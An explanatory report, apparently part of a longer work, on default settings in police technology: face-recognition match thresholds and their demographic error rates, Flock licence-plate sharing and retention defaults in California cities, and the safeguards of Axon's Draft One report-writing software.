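In June 2020, during the protests that followed the killing of George Floyd, Amazon barred police from using Rekognition's face comparison for a year. In May 2021 it extended the ban until further notice, according to Reuters' *Amazon extends moratorium on police use of facial recognition software* (2021). The ban was still in the service terms that AWS updated in May 2026. It covers police departments' use of face comparison in criminal investigations and exempts searches for missing persons.

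In August 2026 Amazon's documentation still gave the default threshold as 80 per cent, and the filter that rejects poor photographs was off unless the customer turned it on. If Amazon lifted the moratorium, a police force whose software set no threshold would get the same 80 per cent threshold that the ACLU tested.

Amazon's contract sets separate conditions for law enforcement agencies that use Rekognition in criminal investigations, but they do not include a minimum threshold. A trained person must examine the evidence independently before anyone acts on an identification, and the agency must publish a description of how it uses face recognition.

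The moratorium's scope is also unclear. The terms define "law enforcement agency" broadly, but the ban mentions only police departments. In 2024, after the US Justice Department disclosed that the FBI was using Rekognition, Computer Weekly asked Amazon whether the ban applied to federal agencies. Amazon denied relaxing the ban and said nothing in the disclosure showed the FBI breaking it. Biometric Update's *AWS says it's keeping its word on cops' use of Rekognition* reports that Charles Forrest, a former employee, alleges in a British lawsuit that Amazon sold Rekognition to UK police despite the ban, and that Amazon denies this.

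A ban on police departments does not cover armed forces. Hürriyet Daily News' *Israeli army uploads Palestinian photos to Amazon for facial recognition* describes a November 2026 report in The Guardian that the Israeli military had uploaded 3.5 million photographs to Amazon's cloud for face recognition of Palestinians. The leaked documents do not show what threshold the military used, and AWS said it could not see its customers' workloads, according to Bureau of AI's *Israeli military reportedly uploaded 3.5 million Palestinian photos to Amazon Rekognition*. If so, Amazon cannot check whether any customer follows its advice on thresholds.

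Wood suggested in 2018 that the government could specify the confidence levels police must meet. Congress has not done so. In September 2026, lawmakers reintroduced a bill that would require Congress to explicitly approve federal biometric systems (Kimery, 2026, *US lawmakers revive broader federal biometric surveillance moratorium*).

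## Choosing a match threshold

An agency that sets a match threshold has to decide how many missed suspects it will accept to avoid one false match. It can make this decision in seven steps.

1. State what the search is for and what happens to a person whose face it returns.
2. Test the software on photographs like those in real cases.
3. Measure missed people and false results separately for each demographic group.
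4. Estimate how often the person sought is in the gallery.
5. Weigh the cost of a false result against the cost of a missed person.
6. Set the value.
7. Record why.

The Police National Database, which British police forces share, is a good practice case because the government has published a detailed test of its face-search software. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the test, forces run about 25,000 face searches a month against some 19 million custody images, which are photographs of people they have detained.

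### What happens after a match

The Home Office says that police treat database results as intelligence, not evidence. A trained operator compares the faces, and an investigating officer then reviews any match and looks for other evidence. If everyone followed this procedure, a false match would do an innocent person little harm. It would take up a few minutes of police time, and the person in the photograph would never know.

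UK police inspectors reported in November 2026 that some investigators did not know that a facial recognition result was only intelligence, and that some made too few further enquiries before acting on one (Bot Mutiny, *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests*, 2026).

The checks can also fail even when officers carry them out. In January 2026 police arrested Alvi Choudhury, a software engineer in Southampton, for a burglary more than 100 miles away in Milton Keynes, a town he had never visited. *The rise of facial recognition policing* (Wilding, 2026) reports that he spent ten hours in a cell before anyone questioned him, and that the officers then laughed at how little he looked like the suspect. His photograph was in the database because police had mistaken him for a suspect in 2021, when he was the victim of an attack. The force investigating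 the burglary told him that officers had themselves compared the images before the arrest.

An agency should estimate the harm from a false match by looking at what its officers did with earlier ones. It also needs a separate threshold for each use, because police search the same database to identify missing and dead people, and a false match there does not usually put anyone at risk of arrest.

### Testing on realistic photographs

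The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) tested the database's algorithm, made by Cognitec, with photographs of 401 volunteers, mostly actors and extras, with some police cadets. The laboratory, the UK's national measurement institute, built a gallery of about 180,000 custody images with equal numbers of Asian, Black and white women and men. It then ran 3,513 searches for volunteers who were in the gallery and 3,914 for volunteers who were not.

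With no threshold, the algorithm ranked the right face first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches and second in two. It could not process the photograph in the remaining search. The table gives the results with a threshold. Its last two columns apply these results to 1,000 searches in which 100 of the people sought are in the gallery. Any match in the other 900 searches would be wrong.

| Threshold | TPIR | FPIR | Right results per 1,000 searches | False results per 1,000 searches |
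|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 100 | 293 |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 100 | 118 |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 99 | 24 |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 97 | 2 |
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 92 | 0 |

Raising the match threshold from 0.70 to 0.85 removes 291 false matches and about two correct ones. If an agency kept 0.70 to get more leads, most of the extra leads would be wrong.

The photographs were much better than most police evidence, though. Staff retook any that were blurred or showed the volunteer with closed eyes, and the prepared images had about 200 pixels between the eyes, roughly ten times as many as the still that led to Robert Williams's arrest. According to an earlier report on the same collection, *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study* (Mansfield, 2023), the laboratory also photographed each volunteer over only one or two days. The test therefore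 involved no ageing, whereas a custody image may be ten years old.

Real searches use worse images on both sides of the comparison. The inspectors found that users had uploaded pictures that were blurred or showed several faces. Staffordshire Police told Wilding it had searched with composite images, the modern version of a police artist's sketch, although a researcher who helped develop that system described its recognition rates as very poor. In Scotland, a review found that a "sizeable portion" of custody images collected between 2019 and 2024 were unusable for facial recognition, according to Biometric Update's *Poor quality images hold Scottish police facial recognition matches to 2%*.

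Poor photographs lower the scores of true matches, so the real system probably misses more people than the table shows, especially at 0.85 and 0.90. An agency can measure this with the original stills from its own closed cases in which other evidence later proved who the person was. It should run each still twice, once with that person's photographs in the gallery and once after removing them. The first run measures the TPIR and the second the FPIR.

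### Differences between groups

At a threshold of 0.80, the average FPIR of 2.7 per cent combines very different rates.

| Group in the probe image | FPIR at 0.80 | FPIR at 0.85 | TPIR at 0.85 | TPIR at 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black women | 9.9% | 1.2% | 98.0% | 90.1% |
| Black men | 0.4% | 0.0% | 95.3% | 83.0% |
| Asian women | 3.0% | 0.0% | 98.8% | 96.9% |
| Asian men | 5.3% | 0.4% | 99.6% | 99.0% |
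| White women | 0.1% | 0.0% | 96.8% | 92.1% |
| White men | 0.0% | 0.0% | 97.0% | 90.5% |

A search for a Black woman who was not in the gallery returned a wrong face about one time in ten, compared with one in 250 for a Black man and one in 1,000 for a white woman. An agency that tested only by ethnicity would have found a rate of 5.5 per cent for Black people and missed most of the difference between the sexes.

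Raising the threshold to 0.85 cuts the rate for Black women to 1.2 per cent. The National Physical Laboratory judged the remaining differences too small to be statistically significant, but at 0.85 only about eight searches in the whole test returned a wrong face, too few to rule out a real difference. By a rough count, most of those searches were for Black women, and a larger test might well confirm the gap.

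At a threshold of 0.90 the false results disappear, but the missed matches become uneven across racial groups. The algorithm misses 17 per cent of Black men who are in the gallery and 1 per cent of Asian men. A missed match harms a victim whose attacker stays unidentified, though it may not harm the person missed.

A false match puts the person in the gallery at risk, because police will visit that person and not the one in the probe image. Most wrong candidates belong to the same demographic group as the person searched for, so the risk also depends on whom police search for. The National Physical Laboratory estimated who would be wrongly matched at a threshold of 0.70 if the probe images reflected the mix of people whom police arrest. Black women make up about 1 per cent of those arrests but would make up 9 per cent of the innocent people at the top of the candidate list. Asian men would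 make up 27 per cent of those innocent people, compared with 7 per cent of arrests, and white men 29 per cent, compared with 69 per cent of arrests.

### How often the person is in the gallery

When a larger share of the people police search for are in the gallery, more searches can succeed, and a strict threshold rejects more correct matches. Police rarely know this share, because a search that finds nobody looks the same whether the person was not in the gallery or the software failed to match them.

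They can estimate it from the share of searches that return any face, h. Ignoring the few searches for people in the gallery that return only a wrong face, h = m × TPIR + (1 − m) × FPIR, which rearranges to

m = (h − FPIR) ÷ (TPIR − FPIR).

The estimate works best at a strict threshold, where false results add little to h. Liberty Investigates' *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* cites National Police Chiefs' Council documents showing that 14 per cent of searches returned a possible match under a stricter threshold, which forces soon had reversed. With the laboratory's rates at a threshold of 0.85, an h of 0.14 gives an m of about 0.14. The true m would be higher if poor photographs kept many people in the gallery from reaching the threshold.

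The figure is lower in Scotland, where almost 98 per cent of police searches produced no match or lead, according to the Scottish Biometrics Commissioner. The remaining 2 per cent is closer to a minimum for m, since a person can be in the gallery without the software or the operator finding them, so 0.1 is a reasonable guess for ordinary British searches. An m of 0.5 might apply to a unit that mostly looks for people with criminal records.

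### Weighing the two errors

Let C_miss be the cost of missing a person who is in the gallery, and C_false the cost of a search that returns only innocent people. The average cost of a search at any threshold is

m × (1 − TPIR) × C_miss + (1 − m) × FPIR × C_false.

When the threshold rises, the extra misses cost m × (fall in TPIR) × C_miss, and the false results avoided save (1 − m) × (fall in FPIR) × C_false. The higher threshold is better when the saving exceeds the cost, which happens when

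C_false ÷ C_miss > (fall in TPIR ÷ fall in FPIR) × m ÷ (1 − m).

Raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.85 lowers the TPIR by 1.6 points and the FPIR by 2.5, a ratio of 0.64. Raising it from 0.85 to 0.90 lowers them by 5.5 and 0.2 points, a ratio of 27.5. The last two columns below show how harmful a false result must be, relative to a missed person, for each increase to be worthwhile.

| Increase | Multiplier of m ÷ (1 − m) | When m = 0.1 | When m = 0.5 |
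|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 to 0.85 | 0.64 | 0.07 | 0.64 |
| 0.85 to 0.90 | 27.5 | 3.1 | 27.5 |

If a tenth of the people sought are in the gallery, a threshold of 0.85 is better than 0.80 unless missing somebody is at least 14 times as bad as a false result. Raising the threshold to 0.90 is better still only if a false result is more than three times as bad as a miss. If half of the people sought are in the gallery, 0.85 is still better than 0.80 when the two errors are equally bad, but very few agencies would have a reason to choose 0.90.

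How bad each kind of error is remains a matter of judgement, but an agency can break that judgement into parts. Suppose, with invented figures, that one in ten false results leads to a wrongful arrest, and that the agency considers a wrongful arrest as bad as failing to identify 20 shoplifters. A false result is then as bad as two misses, before counting the time spent checking it. With m at 0.1, two is well above 0.07 and below 3.1, so the agency should choose a threshold of 0.85. If one in five false results led to a wrongful arrest, a false result would be as bad as four misses, and the agency should choose 0.90.

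Wilding reports that police forces that wanted the looser setting on the national database argued that the bias posed little risk because people made the final decision. In terms of the formula, they were claiming that C_false is very low. That depends on how often officers reject false matches, which a force can measure.

Three things could change the result for the real database, and the first is chance. The rate of 0.2 per cent at 0.85 comes from about eight searches, so the true rate could easily be half or double that. The multiplier of 27.5 could then be between about 14 and 55.

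The results also depend on who is searched for. The laboratory's averages come from roughly balanced groups, but most people whom police arrest are white men, for whom the test found almost no false results at 0.80. Weighting the group results by arrest numbers lowers the FPIR at 0.80 to about 0.6 per cent and raises the first multiplier from 0.64 to about 3.5. An agency that relied on this average might keep 0.80, and Black women and Asian men in the gallery would bear most of the harm. The multiplier for searches for Black women alone is only 0.16. Because the agency must use one threshold for everyone, it should also apply the rule to the group with the most false results.

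The largest uncertainty comes from the test gallery, which had about a hundredth as many faces as the real one. By the arithmetic used for Rekognition, an FPIR of 0.2 per cent in the test could rise to as much as 19 per cent against 19 million images. In that case 0.90 would be worth choosing even if a false result did much less harm than a miss. Poor photographs weaken the case for 0.90, because they would make it miss more people than it did in the test. Only a test on the full gallery with real probe images can show which effect is stronger.

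### Setting the value and recording the reason

If m is 0.1 and the two errors are about equally bad, 0.85 is the best of the five thresholds on the laboratory's figures alone. The police appear to use a lower one. The Home Office says the algorithm finds the true match in over 99 per cent of searches at the operational setting, and in the laboratory's results it does that only at thresholds of about 0.80 or below. The Home Office and the police chiefs' council refused to tell Liberty Investigates which threshold was in use.

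A threshold without a recorded reason is difficult to challenge and easy to carry over by mistake. The record should name the algorithm and its version, since scores from different algorithms are not comparable. It should also give the use, the test, the results for each group, the estimate of m, the judgement about the consequences of errors and the person who made the decision. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of a test of Idemia's planned replacement algorithm for the national database reports no significant difference between groups at some settings, and says that test evidence will guide the choice of setting. Thresholds of 0.80 or 0.85 from Cognitec's scale would be meaningless on Idemia's.

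Outsiders may soon have more power to ask for such records. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) proposes an independent body that could monitor police use of face recognition and enforce standards.

### How long a candidate list should be

The length of the candidate list is a second default. It matters most when there is no threshold, because every failed search then returns that many innocent people.

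A case in South Wales shows the danger of returning a long list of possible matches. Someone who was being stalked gave South Wales Police a picture of the suspect, and an officer ran a face search. The software ranked a Black man 32nd, with a score of 37.3 per cent, and the operator put him forward as a possible match. *Mirren settles unlawful arrest claim against the Chief Constable*, by One Pump Court, the barristers' chambers that helped with his claim, gives 70 per cent as a reasonable score. Officers arrested and handcuffed him, searched his home and car, copied data from his devices and contacted immigration officials, although he is British. About 13 hours later, his solicitor asked to see the picture and immediately saw that it was someone else. The force settled in November 2025, paid damages and apologised.

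The FBI's default of 20 faces or a threshold of 70 would have left him off the list, but the 50 faces that Michigan officials always requested would have included him. The software evidently returned his photograph despite the 70 per cent level. Mansfield found that South Wales Police and London's Metropolitan Police set only a list length, not a threshold, for searches after an event.

The right list length depends on where the true match tends to appear. In the 2025 test, which returned 200 faces per search, the right person never ranked lower than second, so the rest of the list was useless. With blurred images the right person may be much further down, which is why Michigan officials asked for 50. An agency can check by rerunning its closed cases and counting how many more people it finds with lists of 5, 10, 20 and 50 faces.

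Suppose that going from 20 to 50 faces raises the TPIR by five points, an invented figure, and that m is 0.1. In 1,000 searches, the police would find five more people but have to look through 30,000 more faces. With a list that long, an officer is quite likely to come across a convincing lookalike.

A threshold and a short list work better together than separately, provided the software can return an empty list. The phone searches that some British officers use to check a person's identity returned the six highest-scoring faces, with no threshold. Mansfield calculated that a threshold of 0.66 would have lost only five correct matches in the test, and that searches for people outside the gallery would have returned nobody, except in the case of one pair of identical twins. Officers could have taken a better photograph in those five cases, since the problem was mostly reflections in glasses.

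### Why live cameras use 0.60 or 0.64

Live face recognition compares the faces of people walking past a camera with a watchlist of people the police want to find. The system alerts nearby officers to a possible match, and they decide whether to stop the person.

The 0.60 threshold comes from NEC, which set it as the default in NeoFace, the software that the Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police use. In the summer of 2022, the National Physical Laboratory sent volunteers through the crowds at five live deployments in London and Cardiff. It later replayed the video against a watchlist of about 178,000 images at thresholds above and below the default.

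| Threshold | TPIR | FPIR in the test | Expected FPIR with a watchlist of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.56 | 94% | 1.15% | 0.065% |
| 0.58 | 88% | 0.48% | 0.027% |
| 0.60 | 85% | 0.25% | 0.014% |
| 0.62 | 82% | 0.05% | below 0.004% |
| 0.64 | 79% | 0.00% | below 0.004% |

At a threshold of 0.56, 22 of the 33 volunteers who had a false match were Black, although Black volunteers made up only 29 per cent of those tested. Mansfield found no statistically significant difference between groups at 0.60, the vendor's default, and recommended that value or higher where possible. But only six volunteers had a false match at 0.60, four Black and two Asian, which is too few to show that the system treats groups equally. According to Wilding, the researcher Pete Fussey made the same objection when the Metropolitan Police cited the test as proof that its system was free of bias.

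Loosening the presets that decide which faces are clear enough to compare also raised the true positive identification rate at a threshold of 0.60 from 85 to 89 per cent, and the false positive identification rate from 0.25 to 0.30 per cent. An agency that changes these presets should therefore repeat its test of the threshold.

British authorities have since moved to 0.64. The Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026) lists it as the minimum setting, with watchlists of about 16,800 entries, and the government's *Live facial recognition deployment in November 2025* gives the same threshold for cameras at the port of Holyhead. Neither record includes a reason, but the authorities probably chose 0.64 because it was the lowest threshold with no false matches in the 2022 test. At that setting, the cameras missed 21 per cent of the people on the watchlist, compared with 15 per cent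 at 0.60.

Whether the move was worthwhile depends on the false match rate, which is hard to determine. The Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology says the Metropolitan Police used a threshold of 0.60 in 2024–25, when the cameras scanned more than three million faces. Mansfield estimated about one false match per 6,000 people at that setting, which implies some 500 false alerts, but the force counted ten. Either the cameras were already using a higher threshold, or the error rate in the test was much higher than in a real crowd.

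The rule for raising a threshold leads to opposite decisions in these two cases. The force's true alerts suggest that roughly one passer-by in 1,200 was on the watchlist. If the test's error rates are right, raising the threshold from 0.60 to 0.64 is worthwhile when a false alert is more than about a third as bad as missing a wanted person. If the cameras produced only ten false alerts at 0.60, raising it is worthwhile only when a false alert is more than about 15 times as bad as a miss.

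A false alert usually does less harm than a false result in an investigation, because the officer can compare the person with the photograph on the spot. The Metropolitan Police had 12 false alerts in 2025, and none led to an arrest, according to its *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition*. A false alert can still be unpleasant. Shaun Thompson, a Black campaigner against knife crime who took the force to court, said officers questioned him for more than 20 minutes and made him show identification.

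Eight of the ten false alerts in the earlier report involved Black people. The force said that the sample was very small and the imbalance not statistically significant, according to BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*. Whether the imbalance is significant depends on the baseline used for comparison. If a quarter of the people scanned were Black, eight or more of the ten false alerts would involve Black people by chance less than once in 1,000 times. If half of all alerts involved Black people, it would happen about once in 18 times.

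Essex Police's *Live Facial Recognition* (2026) gives a much fuller account of how a force chose its threshold. Essex uses software from another company, Corsight, with a scale on which 55 is an ordinary setting. The force paused its cameras after a University of Cambridge study found that the software was better at identifying Black men than people in other groups, and waited for a second study. Science & Technology in Policing's *Fairness and Accuracy of Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition Algorithm* summarises the second study, which found no statistically significant differences between groups at 55 or 63.

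The police's chief scientific adviser, Paul Taylor, then advised Essex not to go above 55, because the cameras would miss too many offenders. He said that 51 was possible, but that finding 1.7 per cent more people might not justify 0.23 per cent more false alerts. The trade-off is worse than those percentages suggest, because the first applies to the few people on the watchlist and the second apparently to everyone else. If one passer-by in 1,000 is on the watchlist, then among a million people the lower threshold finds 17 more of them and causes about 2,300 more false alerts. The force was right to stay at 55, although Essex does not say what size of watchlist the 0.23 per cent refers to, and a short one would produce fewer false alerts.

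### Lower thresholds in urgent searches

A match threshold that suits a shoplifting case may be too strict when a child is missing or a gunman is still at large. Failing to find the right person is far worse in these cases, and the police can spare the staff to check many false matches. Investigators may also have a good reason to expect the person to be in the gallery.

If a miss is 50 times as bad as a false result, C_false ÷ C_miss is 0.02. With m at 0.5, the laboratory's figures imply that raising the threshold from 0.70 to 0.75 is worthwhile if this ratio is above 0.015, and raising it from 0.75 to 0.80 is worthwhile only if the ratio is above 0.048. The best of the tested thresholds is therefore 0.75. At that threshold, 13 per cent of searches for people outside the gallery return a wrong face. With a gallery as large as the real one, nearly all such searches might return one.

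The case for a low threshold is weaker if urgency also makes a false result more dangerous. Officers who think they have found an armed man are more likely to use force and less likely to spend an hour on other checks. If a false result became five times as bad, the ratio would be 0.1 and the best threshold would be 0.80. A low threshold is easiest to defend when officers can rule people out quietly, by checking records or phoning a relative.

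Essex followed advice not to set the threshold below 50 without an exceptional operational need. A force could apply the same idea to searches after an event by having a senior officer approve a lower threshold for one search, record the reason, and keep the usual threshold for the next. Otherwise the urgent setting may become the new default, as the 50-face setting did in Michigan.

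## Settings for data sharing and for records of AI use

Some settings control which other police forces may search an agency's records, or whether a police report carries a notice that software drafted it. An agency cannot test these settings by counting right and wrong results, as it can with a match threshold. The software can work exactly as its makers intended and still do harm, and the people using it may see nothing go wrong.

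### How licence plate readers share what they record

A licence plate reader is a roadside camera that photographs every passing vehicle. Software reads the plate and stores it with the time, the place and the vehicle's make and colour. It also checks each plate against "hot lists" of vehicles that police are looking for, and alerts officers to matches. Flock Safety, an Atlanta company, is the largest American provider. Thousands of police agencies in 49 states can search and share its data (Rankin and Lauer 2026, *Flock Safety says it will totally be better about (not) giving your*).

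An agency can share its cameras by approving other agencies individually or by joining a statewide or nationwide "lookup", which lets every agency in that pool search them. *Is Our Flock of ALPR Cameras Properly Tended?* (2026), an inquiry by the San Mateo County Civil Grand Jury, a citizens' panel in California, describes the first method. Each agency decides whether others can see its cameras on a map and ask for access, and whether the system approves requests automatically. After approval, the other agency's officers can search the cameras without asking again.

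If police agency A shares its cameras with agency B, and B shares its own with agency C, C still cannot search A's cameras. But an officer at B can run a search as a favour to someone at C and pass on the answer. The log will then show an ordinary search by B. The grand jury calls this "side-sharing" and found no technical control that prevents it.

### Mountain View

Mountain View, a city in Silicon Valley, approved a pilot of Flock license plate cameras in May 2024. A California law known as SB 34, in force since 2016, bars police from sharing plate data with federal or out-of-state agencies. The city's own policy also required other California agencies to get permission from the Mountain View police before searching the city's cameras.

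The software followed neither rule. According to the City of Mountain View's *City statement on Flock Safety Automated License Plate Reader System* (2026), Flock had turned on a "nationwide" search setting for the city's first camera without the police department's permission or knowledge. Federal agencies searched that camera's data between August and November 2024. These agencies included offices of the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives in Kentucky and Tennessee, Langley Air Force Base in Virginia, an air force base in Ohio, the Lake Mead National Recreation Area, and the inspector general of the General Services Administration, which manages federal property.

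The statewide setting exposed far more, covering 29 of the city's 30 cameras from the start of the programme in August 2024 until police turned it off on 5 January 2026. The Mountain View Voice, a local newspaper, found that more than 250 California agencies that lacked the city's permission made roughly 600,000 searches between December 2024 and December 2025. The city had approved about 75 agencies.

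That is about 1,500 searches a day for a city with 30 cameras. Most of those officers were probably searching every camera open to them, with no particular interest in Mountain View. The figure therefore shows how many people could have found a car there, not how many did. The city had redacted the reasons for the searches, and Flock had kept no records showing whether the federal searches returned any plates. The city said that the immigration agency ICE was not among the federal agencies.

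Federal access was limited largely by chance. Installation was slow, and the nationwide setting was off again before the second camera went up, about six months after the first, so only one camera could be searched while the setting was on.

The police had been auditing the system throughout, but mainly their own officers' searches. They looked harder at outside searches after the Voice asked for the records in July 2025. The police chief, Mike Canfield, shut down all 30 cameras on 2 February 2026, and the council voted unanimously on 24 February to cancel the contract, according to the Palo Alto Daily Post's *Mountain View Council votes to get rid of license plate cameras* (2026). The city had paid Flock $154,650, and it lost a tool that Canfield said had helped in 194 burglary cases and in identifying or arresting 41 suspects.

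An approved list would not have removed every risk. Mountain View had approved the police department in El Cajon, near San Diego, which made about 7,000 searches in the same period. California's attorney general was suing El Cajon for allegedly sharing plate data with more than 100 out-of-state agencies. Mountain View removed the department after the Voice asked about it.

### Los Altos and Palo Alto

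Officials in neighbouring Los Altos told San José Spotlight that Flock had enabled both lookups on the city's cameras without notice or permission. In the first two months of 2025, the city's logs recorded 20 searches by out-of-state police with "immigration violation" as the reason.

The city manager doubted that those officers had reached the city's data, because the log lists agencies across the wider Flock network. One entry supports the doubt, since the search appeared in the Los Altos log even though the officer had filtered out every network outside Arizona. Only Flock could check its internal records, so the city could not settle the question itself.

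Palo Alto also required written agreements before sharing, and its police department too was unaware of Flock's nationwide lookup. A statement by the Palo Alto Police Department (2026) describes the lookup as a feature that Flock added in late 2023 and that many users did not know about. The department learned of it in December 2025, more than a year after Flock had switched it off there. Before then, city leaders had told public meetings that, as far as they knew, out-of-state agencies had no access. Police said Flock had confirmed that outside agencies received no Palo Alto plate records, because none matched their searches.

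### Factory default, installation choice or later change

Knowing who set a value, and when, helps prevent the same harm from happening again. If the value came from the factory, every customer should check for it. If an installer chose it, only some customers may have it. A later change can also undo a careful installation.

| Setting | When it was on | What the evidence suggests |
|---|---|---|
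| Mountain View, nationwide | August to November 2024 | On from the day the first camera went live, so a factory default or an installer's choice |
| Mountain View, statewide | August 2024 to January 2026 | The same |
| Los Altos, both | Start date unknown | Unresolved |
| Palo Alto, nationwide | 2023 to October 2024 | Added later by the police account, though logs show out-of-state searches by July 2023 |

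According to the Mountain View police's report to the council, described in Mountain View Voice's *Mountain View police recommend terminating license plate camera contract* (2026), an administrator could turn either lookup on or off with a single click. In 2024 the system kept no log of those clicks, so Flock could not establish how the nationwide setting came on or went off. The report also says that nobody from Flock had mentioned either lookup in the onboarding calls, the tutorial or any other meeting.

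Several cities independently found the same setting turned on, and a factory default is the simplest explanation. According to the grand jury's timeline, Flock disabled nationwide sharing "by default" in February 2025, which suggests that it had not been off by default before. But the grand jury also describes nationwide access as something agencies could enable. The Santa Clara County sheriff's office, another Flock customer, told San José Spotlight that it had made sure no nationwide lookup was on and reviewed camera activity weekly. This shows that an agency could find the setting if it knew to look, but not whether the setting was on when the sheriff's staff first checked.

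Eric Atstupenas, a lawyer for the Massachusetts police chiefs' association, says in Security Management's *Clocking Flock* that some platforms share data broadly by default. An agency that doesn't deliberately choose its own setting therefore leaves the most important decision about the data to the default.

### Flock's answer

A Flock spokeswoman told the Palo Alto Daily Post that the settings "are always under the control of the agency". In an email to California police on 3 February, Flock Safety (2026) also wrote that customers could see their sharing settings at all times. Both statements may be true of what the administrator's screen allowed, but by the Palo Alto police's account Flock turned off the city's nationwide lookup in 2024, so the agency was not the only party that could change the settings. KTVU's *2 Bay Area mayors disagree over ending Flock surveillance contracts* reports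 that Flock's spokesperson did not answer direct questions about how the Mountain View mistake happened.

A month later, Flock Safety's tone had changed. In *Flock Implements Enhanced Guardrails Across California to Ensure Lawful and Responsible Use* (2026), the company took "full accountability" for inadvertent sharing by some California agencies and said poor logging made it impossible to determine the cause in some cases. Its chief legal officer, Dan Haley, said Flock had relied on each agency and its lawyers to configure the tools, and had realised in 2025 that vendors needed to take a more active role.

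The company's changes since then are of different kinds, and the differences decide how much protection each one gives.

| Date | Change | What kind of setting it is |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Removed nationwide lookup in California | Fixed limit |
| June 2025 | Blocked new sharing between California and out-of-state agencies | Fixed limit |
| July 2025 | Blocked searches that contain certain words about immigration or reproductive healthcare | Applied to all of California; elsewhere an administrator has to turn it on |
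| December 2025 | Made officers pick an offence type before searching | Active choice |
| April 2026 | Introduced Audit Assistance, which flags unusual searches | Optional at first; compulsory by the end of 2026 |
| August 2026 | Cut standard storage from 30 days to 7 | Default for new customers |
| By the end of 2026 | Requires a case code for each search, with a bypass for emergencies | Compulsory entry |

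The fixed limits seem to have worked. The San Mateo grand jury found that no agency in its county was sharing data outside California as of December 2025, and credited Flock's stricter defaults for most of the improvement. El Cajon was the only agency in California still sharing data out of state.

The word filter is weaker, because an officer can type something else. The grand jury examined a year of searches that reached one local agency's cameras and found that officers had entered only "Investigation" as the reason for 13.1 per cent of them. The list of offence types makes such entries harder, but an officer can still pick the wrong offence.

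Local agencies still decide whom to share with inside California. In April 2026, Woodside shared its cameras with three other agencies and San Bruno with 335. None of the county's written policies gave guidelines for sharing within the state, though several agencies could explain which requests they approved. Some police told the grand jury that wide access helped them solve their cases. Others said it would not help them solve more crimes and could lose them local support.

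Wide access within a state can matter as much as access from outside it. *Police Accountability Board Recommendations to Council* (Berkeley Police Accountability Board, 2026) reports that a July 2025 audit found outside agencies had used the statewide lookup to search Berkeley's plate data with the terms "ICE" and "CBP" (Customs and Border Protection). The board also objected to a clause in Flock's proposed contract that lets the company upgrade its platform without the customer's consent. In the board's reading, that clause let Flock activate the lookups in Mountain View without asking.

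Officials in Eugene, Oregon, and Cambridge, Massachusetts, criticised Flock for leaving cameras on after the cities had asked it to turn them off, according to The Record's *California city turns off Flock cameras after company shared data without authorization*.

### How long to keep the plates

For nine years Flock kept plate records for 30 days unless a state or local rule set a different period. In August 2026 its chief executive announced a new default of seven days (Langley, 2026, *Flock Updates Privacy, Accountability, Security, and Transparency Safeguards*). Langley said over 90 per cent of searches without a full plate number took place within a week, and that detectives would be able to preserve particular records for an active case.

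The new setting gives drivers more privacy. A car that passes a camera every morning has 30 records in the database under the old setting and seven under the new one. A monthly appointment would also show up in 30 days of records but usually not in seven.

Deleting records early can hinder investigations. Police may learn of a crime, or of the vehicle involved, weeks later, when the record that would have helped is gone unless someone thought to preserve it. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, cited cold cases when he vetoed a 2025 bill that would have limited how long police could keep such records. By contrast, New Hampshire requires deletion within minutes, the law professor Andrew Ferguson told Security Management.

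Existing customers keep their current storage period under Flock's change. Langley calls those periods "democratically approved", and in some cities a council did vote for 30 days. In others, 30 days may just have been the system's default, and evidence that people tend to keep defaults suggests many of those cities will stay there. The ACLU's *Despite New Updates, Flock's Creepy Cameras Remain Major Civil Liberties Threat* warns that the benefit depends on the details, since agencies can still set whatever period their rules allow.

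Written policy is not a reliable guide to the setting in use. The San Mateo grand jury compared the storage periods in 17 agencies' policies with those in Flock's public pages and contracts. Five policies did not match, and a sixth gave no period.

### Why optional logging and auditing fall short

Sixteen weeks after Flock launched Audit Assistance, an optional safeguard, a little over a third of its customers had adopted it. That is fast for new software, but nearly two-thirds still lacked a tool that had already proved useful. In August 2026 Savannah, Georgia, fired six police employees accused of searching for friends and family and of letting an outside officer use the city's cameras. Rankin and Lauer report that the department learned of the misuse through Flock's voluntary audit function. They also cite a Washington Post count of nearly 50 cases in which officers were charged with or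 accused of unauthorised use, many involving partners or relatives.

Agencies can keep logs without learning anything from them. Mountain View had records of outside searches but did not study them closely for more than a year. Atstupenas says that officers behave differently when they know supervisors read the logs than when they know only that the logs exist.

### How Draft One writes a police report

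Draft One, software that drafts police reports, shows the same problem with a different kind of record. Axon, which makes Tasers and most of the body cameras that American police wear, launched it in 2024. After an incident, the software transcribes the audio from the officer's camera. A language model like the one behind ChatGPT then turns the transcript into a police report narrative, with marked gaps where the officer has to add details. The officer fills the gaps, edits the text and signs the report.

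The model writes its draft from a transcript of what people said, without using the video. If an officer shouts "stop resisting" at a man who is standing still, the draft may describe resistance. Only the officer, or someone who watches the video, can catch the error.

Axon sells the product with several safeguards that each agency can adjust.

| Safeguard | What it does | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
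| Limit by type of offence | Restricts the tool to certain incidents | Axon's preset covers minor incidents and leaves out arrests and felonies; the agency can widen it |
| Disclosure | Adds a notice that AI helped to write the report | The agency, which can also change the wording, unless a law requires a notice |
| Forced edits | Stops an officer from using the draft until the officer has changed some of it | The agency |
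| Gaps and sign-off | Makes the officer supply missing details and take responsibility for the text | Built into the product |

The offence limit is a protective default, and some agencies soon moved away from it. When the Associated Press looked at early users in 2024, police in Oklahoma City were using Draft One only for minor incidents without arrests, but officers in Lafayette, Indiana, and Fort Collins, Colorado, could use it for any kind of case. This is what we would expect from the Kentucky bail results, since the cautious setting takes up staff time.

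### The first draft that nobody kept

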